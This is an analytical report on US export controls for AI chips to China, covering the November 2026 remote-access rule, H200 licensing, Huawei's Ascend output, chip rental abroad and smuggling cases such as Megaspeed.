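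The laboratory test also lets the government collect its 25% as an import duty, because chips from Taiwan now enter the United States on their way to China. Trump proclaimed a 25% tariff on such imports in the same week as the BIS rule.

Eight months after blocking the H20, the US allowed exports of a chip with almost seven times its arithmetic speed. But a US licence does not guarantee a sale, because China also limits imports.

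### The remote access rule of November 2026

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips that they could not buy. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same hardware would have needed a licence.

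BIS narrowed this freedom with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it issued on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, meaning it applies before the public has commented, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

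Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule's summary stresses training, but BIS says the rule is meant to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models.

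The requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country. It doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, because nobody exports or transfers hardware abroad in that case.

The rules treat computing power as significant above an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. These would cost about $20 million by Epoch AI's price estimate for 2025, and would draw a little over one megawatt at the power use per GPU that CoreWeave reported. For the B200, the threshold is about 330 chips, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

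Capacity below the limit is still useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its December 2024 model, V3, took about 2.8 million H800 hours. A cluster of 760 H800s could complete that training in about five months.

**Linked data centres.** Morrison Foerster explain that BIS counts facilities together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings.

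Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at one site in Malaysia and 300 at another. The first contract gives it 7.9 million TPP and the second 4.7 million. Neither contract needs a licence if the sites operate separately. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million TPP and the operator is over the limit. The law firm advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese companies from the rest.

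**Chips already abroad.** The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes after delivery. A Malaysian operator that bought H100s for local customers in 2024 now needs a licence before it rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Unlike many US export controls, the rule has no exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of US content, so it still applies if the chips are installed in a foreign-made server.

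Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to operators that plan to replace their hardware every few years, because they could be left without new chips.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the models that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

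The exception will be hard to police, because recommenders run on the same accelerators as language models. A Chinese company with both a video app and a chatbot could rent thousands of chips for the app, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company was also using some of them for the chatbot.

The rule adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries where sending advanced chips requires a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these five countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

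This requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as someone reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. Google can therefore ship accelerators to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. The exclusion covers only the new country requirement, so Google would still need a licence under the data-centre control to rent more than 12 million TPP of those chips to a Chinese company.

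**Chip designers.** BIS also tightened the presumption it imposed on foundries in 2025. Designers based in a country that needs a licence for accelerators, or with a parent company in one, now have fewer ways to show that their chip is not an accelerator. This could affect a start-up in Singapore that designs large chips on an advanced process, even if it has never worked on AI.

BIS has now formally removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, several exceptions to it and the control on model weights. It kept an exception for shipments needed in chip manufacturing. It also kept the Diffusion Rule's worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The data-centre control depends on this worldwide version, because BIS needs authority over a chip that goes from Taiwan to Japan to restrict who rents it there.

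### Costs and objections

Malaysia has the most obvious reason to complain. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rules but asked Washington to clarify the licensing process and the limits on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

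Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim went further on 1 December. He accepted US conditions on what American companies do in Malaysia but rejected any that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His remarks concern chips produced in Malaysia, so they seem to cover wider trade talks as well as the BIS rule.

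Local operators can fairly object that the rule puts them at a disadvantage in their own country, because a licence takes time and a customer in a hurry may choose the US company that does not need one. The US government replies that it can hold a US parent company responsible in a US court, which is much harder with a small firm in Johor or Jakarta. That explains the exclusion, but honest local companies may still lose customers because of a risk they did not create.

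Critics can also question the choice of these five countries, since smugglers can move to a sixth. BIS can add countries, which partly answers the objection, but it will usually do so after the trade has moved. The objection is weaker for rental because the data-centre control already applies in every foreign country.

Enforcement is a bigger problem, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but can't see who is using them. The user may be a Chinese company's subsidiary, or a reseller that rents capacity in one country and passes it on in another. BIS therefore relies on suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. A large operator usually knows who its biggest customers are, but a small one that depends on a single Chinese customer has much less reason to look closely.

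The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, more inspectors alone would not have prevented the delay.

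Supporters of the rule hope that heavier penalties will make up for limited supervision. BIS has threatened to put companies that evade the rule on the Entity List, and to impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls the rule an important step towards closing loopholes that China has exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

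The cost to industry depends mostly on how many licences BIS grants, and how quickly. If each H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, 760 of them would earn about $17 million a year, so almost any substantial contract with a Chinese AI company now needs approval. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

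Chip designers will not necessarily lose much while accelerators are scarce, because Nvidia can sell another buyer any chip that BIS keeps out of Malaysia. The owner of a half-finished data centre in Johor can't easily move it. Designers have more reason to worry about the long term, since customers who can't rely on US supply may turn to Huawei, though Huawei's limited production makes that difficult on a large scale for now.

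Lawyers also dispute what the rule implies about earlier data-centre deployments. BIS calls the data-centre control a "logical extension" of existing rules and notes that companies already needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about those deployments as significant but contestable. If Chinese customers' remote use already made some shipments illegal, operators and suppliers could face penalties for business they believed was lawful.

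The operators have a good argument, because BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing was not an export, and companies invested on that basis. The government can answer that those opinions were about the service, while its claim is about the shipment of hardware. It also warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But that warning was limited to those uses, so it would be a poor basis for punishing an operator whose Chinese customer was training an ordinary chatbot.

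### Chip bills in Congress

BIS can relax its rules as quickly as it tightened them, and the changes of 2025 persuaded many members of Congress to put limits into law. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. BIS could then regulate rental directly instead of through the movement of hardware, and could presumably also act on rental inside the United States.

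Three other bills are now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), lawmakers first moved to include them in July 2026, despite Beijing's protests.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it would also block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. BIS does not currently license Blackwells for China, so the act would mainly stop the president from changing that policy, as he did with the H200.

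The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track where advanced chips are after export. Tracking would help inspectors find smuggled chips, but it would not show who is using them over the internet. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt US restrictions on selling equipment to Chinese chipmakers.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the chip bills in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included provisions to further restrict China's access to AI chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate would also have to pass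 the bill before it went to the president.

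## What do Chinese companies buy?

From 2023 to 2025, Chinese technology companies mostly bought accelerators that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy US rules. In 2026 the United States licensed a much faster chip, the H200, but the Chinese government kept most of the supply out of the mainland. Huawei now provides most of the new compute that these companies can buy legally. The buyers named most often in reports of large orders are ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Alibaba. None of them publishes how many accelerators it owns, so the figures below come from Nvidia's accounts, analysts' estimates and anonymous sources.

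### Chips made for the Chinese market

Nvidia began selling the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 in 2023, and Chinese companies bought large quantities of both. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s worth $1 billion for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of GPUs for delivery in 2024.

Chinese companies were buying chips partly because they expected tighter rules, which came in October 2023. Exporters were supposed to have 30 days to adjust, but within a week the US government told Nvidia to stop unlicensed sales immediately. The buyers kept the chips that had already arrived but lost many of those they had ordered for 2024. Nvidia said China's share of its data-centre revenue, historically 20–25%, had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage by the quarter to January 2024.

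Sales recovered with the H20. In mid-2024 SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s that year, at $12,000 to $13,000 each. Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, roughly as many as Meta. But many of the Chinese orders were for the H20, which is much slower than the H100s Meta was buying. A million H20s have the computing power of only 150,000 H100s, though their combined memory bandwidth equals that of 1.2 million H100s.

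Demand rose again in early 2025, when DeepSeek's models became popular and Chinese companies needed more chips for inference. The Information reported that they ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Some of this was probably stockpiling, since new restrictions seemed likely. In April the US government began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter, or roughly 370,000 chips, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

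The US government promised in July to grant licences, but sales did not recover. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and blamed geopolitics and competition within China for the lack of large orders. On 31 July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. US rules had caused the earlier falls in sales, but now the Chinese government was discouraging purchases that the US had agreed to allow.

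### The H200 in 2026

President Trump decided to allow H200 sales after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not the Blackwell generation, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). By May 2026 the US had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com.

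A buyer also needed permission from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which decides on each purchase separately. For months it allowed almost no purchases. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the number of chips shipped under the licences was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). US licences did not hold up deliveries. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that same week that the group of licensed buyers was growing.

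Beijing began to relax its position in July, when officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Each company's US licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000, but the Chinese government wanted most of those chips to stay outside the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong.

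Hong Kong lacks the electricity for so many chips. At CoreWeave's 2024 figure of about 1,470 watts per GPU, an allowance of 100,000 GPUs would need nearly 150 megawatts, and ten allowances would need about 1.5 gigawatts. A company could therefore have permission from both governments and still have nowhere to run most of its chips.

At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). But it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in the quarter to 25 October. If these were all H200s, sold at the estimated 2025 price of $22,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 to 110,000 of them.

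Many more H200s were stored in Hong Kong, about 600,000 according to two anonymous sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from 6 November. Another source said that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At the same prices, 600,000 chips would be worth $13–18 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia had reported. Nvidia probably still owned most of the stored chips, which would fit the August report that it held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

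On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia had several possible reasons for halting H200 sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier over his personal conduct. The US government had issued its rule on remote access the day before, though that rule did not end the case-by-case review of H200 licences. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Beijing was still refusing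 large imports, so Nvidia may have had little revenue to lose by stopping.

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. The board said that input from the US government had assured it his return posed no national security risk, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). It is unclear whether the halt continued after his return. By 2 December Huang was again defending licensed sales to China as a way to preserve US influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). That suggests he would like to resume them, but Beijing would still have to approve the imports.

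### The turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei plans to ship the same number. The 2026 chips would have as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's worldwide output.

The type of memory in these chips matters almost as much as their number. The table gives Epoch's median estimates for 2026. The last column divides the total of 880,000 H100e among the chips, counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100.

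| Chip | Number | Source of memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

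Counting only legal sales, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of new compute. Its 880,000 H100e are at least eight times the total for the licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October, the only quarter of 2026 with substantial H200 deliveries. Including smuggled chips makes the comparison less certain. The highest estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 averages 800,000 H100e a year. If smuggling continued at that rate, Nvidia's chips would still supply about as much new compute as Huawei's.

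Peak speed also makes Huawei's chips look better than they are. The 950PR, which makes up half of the year's output by number of chips, has 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, less than half of an H100's. Huawei designed it for prefill, the phase of inference that depends least on memory, and is keeping its scarce HBM for the 950DT. The 950DT has 4 terabytes a second and is better suited to decode, the phase when the model writes its answer.

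Buying Chinese chips for decode can make economic sense even without government pressure. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which has twice the memory bandwidth. A dollar therefore buys the same bandwidth from either company, but about 3.4 times as much peak computing speed from Nvidia, so Huawei is a much worse choice for training.

Software widens Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Leading AI companies have tested CUDA, Nvidia's tools for running code on its GPUs, for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs are using more domestic chips, but Epoch finds that they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. CANN could improve quickly as more labs use it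 and report its faults.

Huawei's Chinese competitors Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own accelerators. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million), more than 40 times that of a year earlier. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, even though only about a fifth of its most advanced chips worked when they came off the production line. To meet that target, Cambricon needs the same scarce memory and factory capacity as Huawei.

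Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He said this before the August deliveries, and he had a reason to stress the loss because he was lobbying to sell more there. The figure also leaves out smuggled chips and Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is a poor measure of which chips they use.

### What limits Chinese production

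Huawei's most immediate problem is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US restrictions took effect in December 2024. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. After that, production of chips with HBM will depend on Chinese memory makers and smugglers.

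CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but only 65% in 2028, because other Chinese chip designers will compete for it. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make about a million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output.

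This gap comes from differences in both memory supply and compute per gigabyte of memory. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028, its memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte rises to 9 times, for a gap of about 100 times. More memory would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than it would now, because Nvidia's chips will provide so much more compute for each gigabyte.

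Much of the difference between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips comes from the manufacturing process. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines because of export controls. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

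Huawei could partly compensate by making larger chips, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of working pieces, called the yield, is approximately

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the piece. The Ascend 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 contains two of about 400. With an invented defect rate of 0.2 per square centimetre, the yield would be 26% for the larger size and 45% for the smaller. Ignoring waste at the edge, a 30-centimetre wafer has room for about 106 large pieces or 177 small ones. It would yield 28 working large pieces or 79 working small ones, enough for 14 chips or nearly 40. This probably explains why Huawei shrank the silicon in its newest accelerator. TSMC reportedly made much of the silicon in the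 910C, but Huawei now relies more on SMIC.

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and then the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the fourfold gain must come from using larger pieces of silicon or putting more of them in each package, both of which make manufacturing harder. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Meanwhile, Epoch estimates that the gap between the two companies' best chips will grow from about 7 times now to 17.5 times in 2027.

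Huawei also plans to connect more chips in each system. Its CloudMatrix links 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a new system due at the end of 2026 will link up to 8,192. Larger systems could work well for models that engineers can split into many small parts. But distant chips in the new system must share connections, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much sharing slows them down.

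None of these plans brings Huawei close to Nvidia's output by 2030. Even in Epoch's optimistic case, where China's total memory production far exceeds most forecasts and 30% of it goes to HBM, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

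These forecasts could be wrong about how fast CXMT grows or how much of its memory goes to Huawei, but only an enormous error would change the ranking. Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's if measured by memory bandwidth, instead of 1%. Huawei could also put slower memory in more of its chips, as it did with the 950PR, and sell them for the tasks that need the least bandwidth.

### A forecast for 2026 that got the mix wrong

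Erich Grunewald, co-author of *How AI Chips Are Made*, forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of it to come from legally imported Nvidia H200s and about 25% from Huawei's Ascend chips made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei. He left out rented compute and warned that the estimates were rough.

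A B300 is about 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit calculations. The forecast therefore implies a total of 740,000 to 800,000 H100 equivalents, including 440,000 to 480,000 H200s. Nvidia's reported sales suggest that the actual number of H200s was between a sixth and a quarter of the forecast number.

Grunewald's forecast of China's H200 purchases was too high because of Beijing. The US issued the licences, and Nvidia seems to have built more H200s for China than he expected the country to buy. Even the limit of 200,000 that Chinese officials reportedly considered would have kept imports below half of his estimate.

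Grunewald's forecast for Huawei, a quarter of his total, was too low. It comes to 180,000 to 200,000 H100e, and Epoch's estimate for the year is more than four times as high. Classification may explain some of the difference, because the 910C contains silicon from TSMC that he might have put in his last category. He expected a shortage of HBM to limit production, and he was right about the shortage, since Ascends with Chinese HBM account for only about 120,000 H100e. But Huawei put slower memory in half of its chips and used stockpiled or smuggled HBM in another third. Because of the slower memory, his forecast was less wrong about useful performance than about peak speed.

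The two errors largely cancelled out. Huawei's output and the licensed H200s total nearly a million H100e, excluding smuggled Nvidia chips and chips from other Chinese designers. That is above Grunewald's central estimate but well within his range of about 350,000 to 1.5 million H100e.

### Purchases limited by Washington and by Beijing

Because of US rules, Chinese companies bought H800s instead of H100s, and they can't legally import B300s. The rules also limit Huawei by restricting its access to foreign factories and memory. But a Chinese barrier had stopped the H200s in Hong Kong. If there really were 600,000 of them, they had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

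Chinese companies would have bought many more H200s if they could have. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers probably wouldn't pay such prices if Huawei's chips met their needs.

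Orders for a less powerful Nvidia product also suggest strong demand. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a chip for professional workstations that US rules allow Nvidia to sell to China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia's production capacity limits sales of this chip. Total Chinese orders exceed six million, but Nvidia may be able to make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. One source said that buyers might get only 5–10% of what they asked for. That gives them a reason to order more than they need, so the orders probably exaggerate demand. The Chinese buyers expect to receive only tens of thousands by early 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026).

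Companies that Beijing steers towards domestic chips have to adapt their software to less mature tools, and either pay more for training compute or find it abroad. The policy gives Huawei and its rivals customers they might otherwise lose to Nvidia, and makes China less exposed to decisions in Washington. The government has most control over data centres that it pays for. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Private companies have had more freedom. The reported plan to allow some H200s for training while favouring Chinese chips for inference is a compromise that uses each kind of chip for what it does best.

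Huang argues that US restrictions help Huawei by giving it a protected market. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, opposes selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The H200 episode weakens Huang's argument, because Beijing kept protecting that market after Washington opened it. Huang could reply that the US controls gave Beijing its reason to do so. After the reversals over the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that a US licence would last. Nvidia's own halt in November 2026 probably strengthened those doubts.

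## How much restricted compute do Chinese users get through rental abroad and smuggling?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought Nvidia chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into mainland China. That is the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the country's AI compute. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Estimates of how much they rent are far less precise, though single contracts have covered thousands of chips.

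Shipping a restricted chip to China without a licence is a crime in the United States. But most lawyers and companies considered it legal to rent the same chip in Malaysia until BIS restricted large rentals in November 2026. BIS now disputes the legal status of some earlier deployments.

### Capacity rented abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The data centres typically use chips from the H100 and A100 families. According to TechSpot, a data-centre executive in Singapore told reporters that renting was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and to stay within the rules.

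Smaller developers did the same. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers travelled to Malaysia in March 2025 to build models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025).

Journalists have established the size of two rentals. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tencent's rental is equivalent to about 34,000 H100e, and INF Tech's to about 5,200 if its chips were also B200s.

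Tan argues that INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the largest models of 2026, but at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, INF Tech's chips could repeat V3's training in a little over three weeks, and Tencent's could do so in less than four days.

At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted US technology through cloud services, though this does not prove that they got it. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, but that most prefer other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

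Chinese developers have negotiated to rent systems with Nvidia's new Rubin chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, but Tom's Hardware points out that they may have to share the capacity and wait for the operator to install it. They also risk losing access, because many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years and the November 2026 rule now requires a licence for any large contract. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 45 times the licensing threshold, and INF Tech's cluster is about seven times.

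The total is much harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper bound by subtracting chips that their owners do not rent out. Of roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million were available to rent. Chinese customers can have used only a small part of those 9 million, because OpenAI, Anthropic and other Western companies rent so much.

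The amount of rented compute can also be estimated from demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up what Chinese AI companies appear to need and arrives at about 2.8 million H100e. That is about a million more than Epoch AI's total for legal, domestic and smuggled chips in China at the end of 2025. Rented capacity could fill much of the gap, so a million H100e is a plausible size for the rental channel. The evidence is weak, however, because the two totals may cover different dates and the larger one involves a lot of guesswork, as its analyst admits.

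### Megaspeed

Megaspeed said its business was rental, but US prosecutors now allege that smugglers also worked on its behalf. The Singapore company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, which is very little for a data-centre operator. It still secured Alibaba as its main customer, borrowed billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview with its China specialist Chris McGuire.

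Megaspeed became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, importing $4.6 billion worth by late 2025. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in its report *Covert Compute* that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to be Blackwells. Some may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

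The 86,000 chips that Nvidia did find make Megaspeed a far larger rental operation than the Indonesian or Japanese one. They would provide 86,000 H100e if they were all H100s and about 195,000 if they were all B200s. It is not clear how much of this capacity Chinese customers used.

On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors unsealed new charges in a smuggling case they had opened in March. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that it had added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant alongside Ruei-Tsang Chang and Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers containing Nvidia chips for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China.

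US law enforcement seems to have officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling for the first time, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Prosecutors also say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao owns a company that makes parts for Chinese missiles and radars, according to Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*.

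The court has yet to hear the evidence. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years, but that he and Chang are fugitives and Liaw is awaiting trial. Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If the audit finds the 50,000 chips in Southeast Asia, the estimates of known smuggling will have to come down.

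### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI has listed the cases of diversion that prosecutors or journalists alleged for 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case, at about 141,000 H100e, and the Megaspeed case together account for almost 90% of the computing power. The next largest case involves about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million.

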